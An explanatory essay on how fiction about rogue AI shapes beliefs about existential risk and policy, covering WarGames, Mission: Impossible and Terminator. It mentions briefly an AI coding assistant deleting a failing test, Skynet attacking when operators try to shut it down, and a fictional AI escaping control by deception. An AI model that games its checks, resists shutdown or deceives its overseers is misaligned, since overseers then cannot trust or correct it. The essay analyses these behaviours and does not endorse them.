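# Fiction about AI, nanotechnology and posthuman villains as a source of ideas about existential risk

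## How a story can change what people believe about a technology

Fiction about technological catastrophe includes novels, plays, films and games in which something people have built, or turned themselves into, threatens to wipe out humanity. The usual villains are rebellious computers, swarms of machines that copy themselves endlessly, and enhanced humans who no longer have any use for ordinary ones. Researchers and governments now seriously study versions of these dangers, which the public first encountered as entertainment. People disagree about whether the fiction has helped, and the question is hard to settle without some idea of how an invented event can change a belief about the real world.

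An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these risks from other catastrophes by whether humanity could ever recover. By that test, a world war fought with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange confined to India and Pakistan would not count, but the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across might.

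Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. This kills the person who asked, though the machine does not hate anybody. Misalignment can also be minor, as when a coding assistant told to make a failing test pass deletes the test.

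A posthuman is a being that is descended from or made out of humans and has abilities far beyond those of any present human, such as a person who has moved their mind into a computer and thinks a thousand times faster. In films, such beings tend to be the enemy. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity permanently failed to become posthuman, so readers who know posthumans from films will find part of his paper the opposite of what they expect.

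### The ancestry of the villains

The tradition goes back to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*. Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life and runs away from him. The creature learns to speak and tries to befriend a family of cottagers, but the son beats him, and he declares "everlasting war against the species". Later he asks Victor for a female companion and promises to take her far from Europe. Victor half builds her, then tears her to pieces because he fears that the pair would have children and start "a race of devils" that might threaten the existence of all mankind. An essay from Aberystwyth University on the fear of technology points out that the criminal brain and the thrown switch of the popular films are not in the novel. It adds that Shelley's creature becomes malignant only because his maker spurns him, whereas the films encourage audiences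 to think him evil by nature.

A century later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined such creatures being mass-produced in his play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the play to Čapek's horror at the mechanised killing of the First World War. In the play, a company makes robots by biological methods to serve as workers, and they rebel and kill all but one of the human beings. Čapek said that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and he complained in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* that the public had given his robots metal limbs and cogwheels. By the 1930s the plot had become what one might call a narrative template, a familiar plot that people use to imagine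 or explain a future. Isaac Asimov, then a young reader and later one of the genre's most famous authors, was sick of it. In a passage quoted by the University of Michigan, he called it a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which people build robots and the robots destroy them. He called the attitude behind it the "Frankenstein complex", an unreasoning fear of robots. He argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters. In his own stories the safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human or stand by while one comes to harm, must obey orders unless they break the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so breaks either of the other two.

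### From plot to expectation

Psychologists use the word availability for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether certain consonants, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first. The right answer is third, but people recall words by their first letter much more easily. A film also supplies an example that is easy to recall. Someone who hears "advanced AI" immediately pictures a metal skeleton with red eyes, thinks of little else, and takes the ease of picturing it as a sign that it is likely.

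A film can influence people's beliefs about a technology even if they know the story is fictional. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) remarked that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date the films set for a nuclear war. They seemed instead to treat the war as something that had happened on another planet similar to Earth, and to reason from it as they would from history. Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, can also make people too calm. People on flood plains tend to prepare for floods of the size they remember, so people may also underprepare for human extinction, which no one has experienced.

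Readers absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, have little attention left for objections and are unlikely to raise them after they finish. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students who reported the most absorption were more likely than the rest to agree afterwards with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need tighter supervision. It made little difference whether the researchers had labelled the text fact or fiction. However, people already inclined to a belief may become absorbed more easily in a story that suits it, so absorption may not explain the students' agreement.

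Cultivation is slower and needs no single memorable scene. The communication scholar George Gerbner, who developed the idea from the late 1960s onwards, proposed that years of television shift a viewer's sense of what is normal, so that heavy viewers, who see a lot of crime on screen, expect more of it on the street. For AI, this would mean that one film about a murderous computer may do very little, but forty years of such films make murder seem the natural thing for a computer to attempt. Asimov was in effect complaining about this. The evidence for cultivation is weaker than its fame suggests. When Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto in 1979, they found that people in high-crime neighbourhoods watched more television and had more reason to be afraid. Once the researchers accounted for neighbourhood crime, the link between viewing and fear largely disappeared.

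Finally, a film title can stand in for an argument. Emilia Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology. She recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first began warning about AI, all its press coverage "had a Terminator in it". The title saves a journalist several paragraphs of explanation, but it also implies claims that nobody has argued for, about the machine's goals and how the fight will go. People can use it to dismiss a worry as easily as to raise one. The cryptographer Matthew Green, for example, once divided the "AI safety" community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and people who had seen *Terminator* too many times.

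Yudkowsky thought such stories do harm mostly by changing which questions people ask. Anyone who starts from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humans in capsules, will picture robot armies and ask who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an "artificial intelligence" might have, or how much depends on the conditions in which people first build one. He compared this to a gun control debate in which the moderator introduces one speaker as a "shooting freak".

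### Two warnings

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, films and novels, they should expect to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. For example, few films show humanity suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successor, because they would be no fun to watch. Yet Bostrom thought such an extinction might be far more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors. He proposed assigning less probability to dramatic hypotheses and more to boring ones, which he said might raise the total probability of existential risks.

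The argument is conditional. Bostrom did not measure the bias, and he described the data on how people misjudge risks in general as ambiguous. A scenario's dullness is also not evidence that it will happen. Bostrom himself ranked the deliberate misuse of replicators, machines that build copies of themselves from material around them, first among sudden extinction risks, although a terrorist with a self-copying weapon would make a very good film plot. The accidental version, grey goo, ranked sixth. He put deliberate misuse first on the grounds that such a weapon looked easier to build than a defence against it, and readers can dispute that reason on its merits.

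Some of the distortions come from what a plot requires. Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* that an AI in a story has to be able to talk to the other characters. She thinks this strengthens an existing habit of mistaking fluent speech for intelligence. In the same article, the novelist L. R. Lam said that stories tend to feature a lone inventor, though real research is far more collaborative.

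Yudkowsky did not think that correcting such distortions one by one would be enough. A forecast assigns probabilities to many outcomes, but a story has to pick one. To show the difference, he wrote a few deliberately unreadable lines of space adventure as a forecast, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. An author can make a character ignorant but cannot write "I don't know" in place of the next event. Yudkowsky used the term "generalising from fictional evidence" for treating the event an author chose as evidence of what is likely to happen.

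He also described the mistake in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Singling out a future as detailed as the one in *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, enough to pick one possibility from 2<sup>100</sup>, though the argument doesn't depend on this illustrative figure. Someone who had collected 98 of those bits would have four candidates left, and a little more evidence would nearly settle the matter. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a possibility onto the shortlist, and a person who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has put it there without that evidence.

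Treating fiction as evidence is a hard habit to break, even for Yudkowsky, who named it. He once heard a man argue that brain-computer interfaces would not raise intelligence much, because a character in a Vernor Vinge novel has such hardware and does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was treating the character as a real person.

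Reassuring stories deserve the same suspicion as frightening ones. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's fiction as a series of design trials and found that the Three Laws repeatedly ran into problems. In one story, a man tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than he is, bends it and ruins the controls of an experiment. Asimov admitted that his plots relied on the laws' ambiguity. His robots, like Čapek's, are poor evidence about whether engineers can make machines safe.

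### When there is little else to go on

The political scientist Daniel Drezner answered Matthew Green's jibe in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argued that people facing a new problem look for a precedent. Human history has very few precedents for the end of the world, and even fewer in which the threat comes from a new technology rather than plague. The best real comparison he had seen for advanced AI was "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give a microbe new abilities to study them. Experts have the same difficulty. The investor Ian Hogarth used both that comparison and *Jurassic Park* when he warned in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like" AI. Drezner was surprised only that people do not use *The Terminator* more often.

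The shortage of real cases convincingly explains why people reason from invented ones, but it only partly justifies doing so, because it doesn't make the invented cases any more informative about what usually happens. Yudkowsky could accept the explanation in full and still call the inference a fallacy.

The case for fiction is stronger when it is treated as a place where possibilities first appear. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) found some of the earliest thinking about human extinction by natural causes among poets and novelists. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville imagined humanity dying out from infertility in 1805, and Byron wrote of a lifeless Earth in 1816. The first mention they found of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines is in an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. They repeat Bostrom's warning,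 but also say that an early taste for such books "undoubtedly" influenced many scholars in the field, though they offer no survey to support this. There is at least one named example in robotics. Clarke cites a report that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, attributed his lifelong fascination to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager.

Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator is itself a very short story. He used it to show how a mistake in a machine's goals could lead to disaster. It does that well, even though it doesn't show how often such mistakes will happen.

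### Four questions to put to a story

Before deciding whether to trust a story, it helps to ask separately what hazard it shows, what causes the hazard, how likely it is, and what remedy the story suggests. A story can answer some of these questions better than others. *Frankenstein* is a good illustration because two scientists have tested Victor's fear that his creatures would outbreed humans.

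The anthropologist Nathaniel Dominy and his co-author Justin Yeakel built a mathematical model of an expanding population of creatures, using human population densities from 1816. In their worst case, a founding pair could drive humans to extinction in as little as 4,000 years (Dartmouth, 2016). This would happen through competitive exclusion, in which one species displaces another that lives off the same resources. Ecologists did not formally define that principle until the 1930s, so Shelley recognized the hazard well before science did. Victor's account of the cause is weaker. He worries that the new race will be malignant, but peaceful creatures could also displace humans by competing for food. The novel does not address how likely the danger is, and neither does the 4,000-year figure, which applies only if somebody makes the creatures. The creature proposes exile in the wilds of South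 America as a remedy, and Victor at first accepts. In the model, that is the worst place to send the creatures, because fewer people lived there to compete with them.

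## Two films watched by presidents: WarGames and Mission: Impossible

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential country retreat, in 1983, and Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there in 2023. Both films are about a dangerous computer. Each president later signed a policy on roughly the same subject, and journalists credited the film. The evidence supports the Reagan story fairly well, although the film changed less than people tend to claim. Most of the Biden story is poorly supported.

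A film informs a policy if officials use something they learned from it in their decision, whereas it speeds a policy up if they would have decided much the same thing anyway, but later or with less attention from senior leaders.

### What Reagan saw and what he asked

*WarGames* opens with two officers in an underground missile base who receive an order to launch. The senior officer cannot bring himself to turn his key, and his junior points a gun at him. The order was a test. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) recounts that so many crews fail it that a computer specialist proposes taking people "out of the loop" and giving the job to the WOPR, a computer that constantly plays the Third World War as a game and looks for ways to improve its score. David Lightman, a teenager searching for new computer games by telephone, reaches the WOPR without knowing what it is. He guesses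 the password, the name of the programmer's dead son, and picks a game called "Global Thermonuclear War". Officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistake the simulation for a Soviet strike. The computer then tries to finish the game with real missiles, and stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

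*WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983, and the Reagans watched it the next night at a screening arranged by Lawrence Lasker, one of its screenwriters. Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembered that everyone was silent at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor, thinking of the scene in which Lightman gets a payphone to work with the ring top of a drink can, said that it could and that he had done it himself.

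The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed the meeting from interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library. The president put down his index cards and described the plot of *WarGames* in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Memos and studies followed. On September 17, 1984, fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of telecommunications and computers.

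### What the experts already knew

Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, based the break-in on "demon-dialing", a technique they had learned about from a hacker, in which a computer rings every number in an area code and records which ones a modem answers. They doubted it would work on NORAD, since the military presumably kept its computers off public telephone lines. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, so he called its public affairs office, which sent the pair to Willis Ware.

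In 1967 Ware had written a paper warning that once many people could connect to a computer from unprotected places, a skilled outsider could break in and browse secret files. He had also helped design the software for NORAD's real computer. He told the writers that the only completely secure computer was one "that no one can use". Some officers, he said, liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

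After touring NORAD, the writers had a drink with its commander, General James Hartinger, who liked their message about keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. Decades later, Lasker recalled Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department was always trying to get humans out of the loop so that it could move faster.

Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to American ones. He was also an old friend of Ware's. Ware had been giving the same warning for sixteen years, and it had now passed from him to two screenwriters, from them to Reagan, and from Reagan back to one of Ware's friends. The film apparently alerted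 Reagan to a danger that Latham already knew about.

### The intruder and the launch computer

*WarGames* combines two hazards: an outsider gets into a military network, and a computer that people have put in control of nuclear launches uses the missiles to pursue a goal that makes sense only in a game. Either hazard could exist without the other. An intruder can steal secrets from a computer that controls no weapons, and a launch computer with no outside connections could still start a war by mistake.

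Ware's testimony about the open ports makes the break-in believable. The launch computer was much less realistic, because the United States had not let a machine decide whether to launch. But officers did depend on computers for their warnings. Rogoway points out in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* that the film opened three years to the day after a faulty 46-cent computer part caused a false alarm of an attack by thousands of Soviet missiles. People checked that warning before acting on it, which is a fair argument for Hartinger's position.

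Reagan's question, as Kaplan quotes it, could have been about either a computer malfunction or a break-in. Weinberg understood Nancy Reagan's version to be about a malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. The critic Roger Ebert also thought the film was a warning about "self-satisfied, sublimely confident thinking machines" that would sooner or later blow everyone up, in a review quoted in smoliva's *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*. Kaplan instead takes the president to have been asking whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. Latham answered the question about break-ins, which was the one he was equipped to answer.

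NSDD-145, in full the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), likewise focuses on the danger that foreign nations, terrorists or criminals will intercept messages or gain unauthorised access to computers. Reagan set up a steering group and a committee and made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the field. The released text, which has a deletion near the end, contains nothing about who or what should control a launch. It does not support the account of David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers largely modelled Lightman, who told MEL Magazine that the rules Reagan brought in after seeing the film put more humans in the loop. A separate campaign against machine control of weapons came later, usually illustrated with Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

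### Would there have been a directive without the film?

The best evidence on this is a CIA routing sheet of September 7, 1983, attached to an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). It shows that a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a Carter-era directive from 1977 on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, and members received a draft that the NSA had prepared. The CIA official who filled in the sheet did not mention *WarGames*, but identified the addition of computers as a significant change, and a controversial one because of the role it gave the NSA.

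The timing and the addition of computers both fit Kaplan's account. They would also fit if the NSA had simply used the revision of an ageing policy to extend its authority, which other agencies certainly worried about. In comments on a later draft, the CIA (1984) objected that departments would lose the right to buy their own computers and word processors. It also wanted the Attorney General to examine whether a military agency could lawfully take responsibility for protecting non-government information. Disputes like these probably took up some of the fifteen months.

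Putting the NSA in charge of the nation's computers was Latham's idea, not the film's, and it was the part of the directive that Congress rejected. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, did not want an agency barred from spying on Americans to have power over private computers, and he got a law passed that overrode the directive. The directive had some effect before then. MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns kept its committee from ever forming, but the Systems Security Steering Group, which sat above the committee, issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* in October 1986.

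*WarGames* probably sped up the policy but did little to inform it. Government computers were multiplying, the NSA wanted to secure them, and a 1977 policy that left them out would have needed revising at some point. Without the film, this might have happened a year later or five years later. The film prompted a president to ask a general a question in front of witnesses, which made the question likely to be answered.

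The early part of the story is well supported. Weinberg was at the screening, and he and Kaplan both describe Reagan bringing the film up with members of Congress. The claim that the question led to the directive depends much more on Kaplan's reconstruction. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says the president watched them to be entertained. His denial is a reason to be cautious about bigger claims for the film, but it doesn't cover computer security.

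A stronger claim about fiction writers and Reagan concerns his 1983 speech on missile defence. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says the speech took language directly from reports by a council led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. If he is right, which can be checked by comparing the reports with the speech, the council informed policy. NSDD-145 borrows nothing comparable from *WarGames*.

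### Hackers in Congress

Congress was considering laws against hacking at the same time. Bankston says that committees watched clips from *WarGames* at their hearings, and he told MEL Magazine that the film was even described at those hearings as a realistic picture of the threat. Hack Curio, a website on hacker culture, also says that legislators screened the film while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which grew out of a narrower law passed in 1984.

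But lawmakers were considering computer crime before the film came out. The House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights' *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months earlier. Real hackers also made the news in 1983. A group of young people called the 414s had got into government and business computers, and one of them testified that September before a House subcommittee investigating computer security. Ware testified before the same subcommittee a month later. Mandel cites the historian Stephanie Schulte's finding that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames scenario" could happen. Reporters got a name for the problem from the film at the same time as they got a real example from the 414s, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

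The film also made hackers very easy to picture as the culprits. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, which had heard Ware, complained in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the media kept focusing on hackers when the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. The FBI agreed in testimony it drafted for the same hearings, which Roberts kept in *Computer Crime* (1983), a file from his time as a White House lawyer. In most of the bureau's cases, the culprit had permission to use the computer. The bureau had also noticed no dramatic increase in computer crime, though it admitted that nobody had good figures.

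The same draft shows that Lightman was not far-fetched. In 1980 the FBI traced break-ins at more than 20 computers in the United States and Canada to a group of middle-school children, who had used a computer at their school and destroyed a Canadian company's inventory and billing figures. About 21 states already had computer-crime laws by the time of the hearings. *WarGames* may have helped persuade Congress to hurry, but in November 1983, five months after the film came out, the Justice Department still hadn't decided whether it wanted a specific federal law.

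### The Entity and Biden's executive order

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped its makers' control. In the first minutes it deceives a submarine's crew with a false target, and their own torpedo comes back and kills them. It then gets into computer networks worldwide and forges voices and images, so the spies hunting it can't trust their own equipment. Most governments in the film want to capture and use the Entity, but Tom Cruise's character wants to destroy it.

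On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, reported for the Associated Press that he had watched the *Mission: Impossible* film to relax one weekend at Camp David. Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about what could go wrong with AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

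That is all the evidence in the story, and it comes from one man making what sounds like a joke. Reed did not say that the film led to the order, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried. The story also gave no date for the viewing, as the entertainment site Popverse noticed, so it does not establish which of the president's decisions came afterwards.

The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, and quoted Reed's remark in support. Daniel Drezner collected more examples, including an AV Club headline saying that Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after seeing the film. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, he found that none of these articles had any information about the order beyond the Associated Press story. Drezner teaches a course that covers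 how popular culture can inform policymaking, but he judged the film's role "modest at best" and suspected that it had made more of an impression on Reed than on Biden.

The order's contents also suggest that the film had little influence on it. Biden required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He told a federal standards agency to write safety standards and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Much of the rest concerned privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, which are not the film's subjects. The closest match to the Entity, the film's AI, is in the order's definition of the powerful models it covered, which lists evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous ability. Researchers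 had been writing about that possibility for years, so officials could have known about it without the film.

The labelling of AI-generated content also has a parallel in the film, since the Entity forges voices. But Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had been shown fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard real voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. Biden's science advisers had devoted two meetings to AI and his cabinet another two, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners at several more. The White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. When it announced the first of them on July 21, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it said it was already developing an executive order.

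All of this would have existed without the film, so the order would very probably have been the same. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The film might still have added some urgency, as *WarGames* seems to have done for Reagan. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that they could not "move at a normal government pace". But Boak and O'Brien attribute the hurry to Biden's belief that the government had acted too late on social media, a mistake he did not want to repeat.

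## Skynet and the campaign against autonomous weapons

In 2013, thirty years after *WarGames*, a coalition of non-governmental organisations called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took up General Hartinger's complaint about getting humans out of the loop. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. Journalists often illustrate their coverage of the campaign with *The Terminator* (1984), and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using such images to frighten people. The survey evidence mostly favours the campaigners, but it does not rule out that the film has had an effect.

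### What Skynet is and why it attacks

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains Skynet to a waitress, Sarah Connor. The company Cyberdyne Systems built it for the American nuclear command, and the military connected it to everything and trusted it to run the country's defences. Then it "got smart". It saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". It started a nuclear war and set machines to hunt down or enslave the survivors. When the human resistance defeated it, it sent a Terminator, a robot covered in living human skin, back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she gave birth to the resistance's leader.

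*Terminator 2* (1991) gives Skynet a history and a different motive, self-defence. Stealth bombers flown by Cyberdyne's computers, without crews, perform perfectly. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. Twenty-five days later it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States. Reese's account in the first film mentions no attempt to shut Skynet down.

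In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a virus, and the military uses Skynet to remove it. By then Skynet runs on thousands of machines, so the heroes have no central computer to blow up. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet's creation, but Legion, an AI built for cyberwarfare, goes rogue in its place.

### The drone over the road

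The weapons that diplomats are discussing are much less dramatic than Skynet. A soldier might, for example, send a drone to circle over a stretch of road and attack anything that matches a stored description of a tank. The soldier wouldn't know which vehicle it would hit, or when, and nobody would look at the target before the drone struck.

Skynet threatens human extinction through the nuclear arsenal, whereas an autonomous drone might mistake a tractor for a tank and kill the family on it, with nobody who can be held responsible. Even frequent mistakes of this kind would not make the drone an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed autonomous weapons as an existential issue. A computer with authority to launch nuclear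 missiles would be closer to Skynet and might be an existential risk, but the main talks on autonomous weapons are not about such a machine because they take place under a treaty on conventional weapons.

The films are also misleading about what makes such weapons dangerous. Skynet becomes dangerous only once it is self-aware, but the drone can kill the wrong people without any awareness or wish to survive, while working exactly as its designers intended. Someone who has learned from the films to watch for a machine turning on its makers would see nothing wrong with it. However, *Terminator 2* gives a perceptive account of how Skynet gets its power. The bombers do well without crews, so Congress hands strategic defence over to Skynet as well. Nobody in that story has to be stupid or wicked, and real armed forces could go the same way if each step seemed to give them an advantage over an enemy.

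The films give a date for the nuclear war but no reason to think it likely. Reports differ on how widely autonomous weapons are already used. ABC News reports that activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but adds that widespread deployment hasn't happened. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. The two reports may be counting different things. A drone that flies itself to a target but waits for a person to approve the strike is autonomous in a loose sense, but it is not what the campaign's name refers to.

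In *Terminator 2*, the heroes destroy the laboratory to prevent the war. This appears to work at the end of the film, but in *Terminator 3* it has only delayed the war, and in *Dark Fate* another AI takes over. This is a reasonable argument for a treaty, since stopping one developer achieves little if a competitor builds the same thing.

### Who brings up the film

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noticed that scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely looked for evidence of it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed key campaign events. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post about this work, she wrote that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, and less from the campaign's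 own organisations.

Some of the headlines in her bibliography fit this. The Wall Street Journal ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" in 2014, borrowing the films' name for the nuclear war, and The Economist ran "Terminator or Robocop?" the year before. But the bibliography also shows that campaigners sometimes referred to films themselves. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign from Human Rights Watch, published a piece in 2014 called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Human Rights Watch had also used "killer robots" in the title of its 2012 report, before the campaign began.

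In a comment on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter explained that her conversations with campaigners suggested the label had always been meant mainly to interest the media, and she thought it had succeeded. She also saw people use science fiction to ease the tension in heated debates, which had little to do with persuading the public. A silly comparison could make people laugh and remind those who disagreed about the weapons that they were all nerds of the same sort. She didn't know what to call this effect and offered a *Battlestar Galactica* mug for the funniest suggestion.

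Opponents of a ban objected to the label from the start. Shortly before the campaign's launch, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify highly complex legal, moral and technological issues. Carpenter replied that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". Some years later, Ed Finn wrote in the New York Times that stories about killer robots were a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence decisions about how it should operate.

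A reader of her blog had the opposite worry, that the term "killer robots" sounds like something from a comic book and makes a serious issue easy to belittle. Matthew Green's joke about people who had watched *Terminator* too many times shows how that can happen.

### Asking Americans about killer robots

McNeal's charge implies that people fear the weapons more when someone calls them killer robots, and Carpenter set out to test this. In 2013 she surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, which matched the sample to the population on age, race, income, party and several other characteristics. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55% opposed autonomous weapons and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

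Half of the respondents read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question referred either to a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or to the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect. But if the campaign had frightened the public into opposing these weapons, the wording should have had a large effect.

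She and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* and summarised for the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, which psychologists call priming, and half saw it afterwards. If films make people afraid of armed robots, the people who saw the list first should express more fear. The researchers also tested again whether the phrase "killer robots" increased opposition.

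In the sample as a whole, neither the phrase nor the priming had a significant effect. The researchers tried various statistical adjustments for other factors that might have hidden an effect of the wording, but still found none. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not wanting machines to decide whom to kill.

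The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter found this only among the most dedicated viewers, and concluded that people need to be immersed in the genre before its stories affect their views on such a policy.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Young and Carpenter could randomly assign people to a question wording or order, but not to a history of watching science fiction. The link between heavy viewing and opposition is therefore a correlation, and it could have causes other than the films. People who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. People who are interested in technology may watch more science fiction and also read more news about drones, and the news may be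 what worries them. Fans may also differ from other people in age or politics. Memory could contribute too, since people who have just objected to armed robots may find it easier to remember having seen *RoboCop*.

The effect of question order among fans is better evidence, because the fans who saw the film list first were chosen at random. It suggests that reminding fans of these films can harden their answers, as one would expect from availability, at least until the end of the survey. But the most dedicated fans are a small part of a sample of 1,000, and a result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely than most to be a fluke, so another team would need to repeat it.

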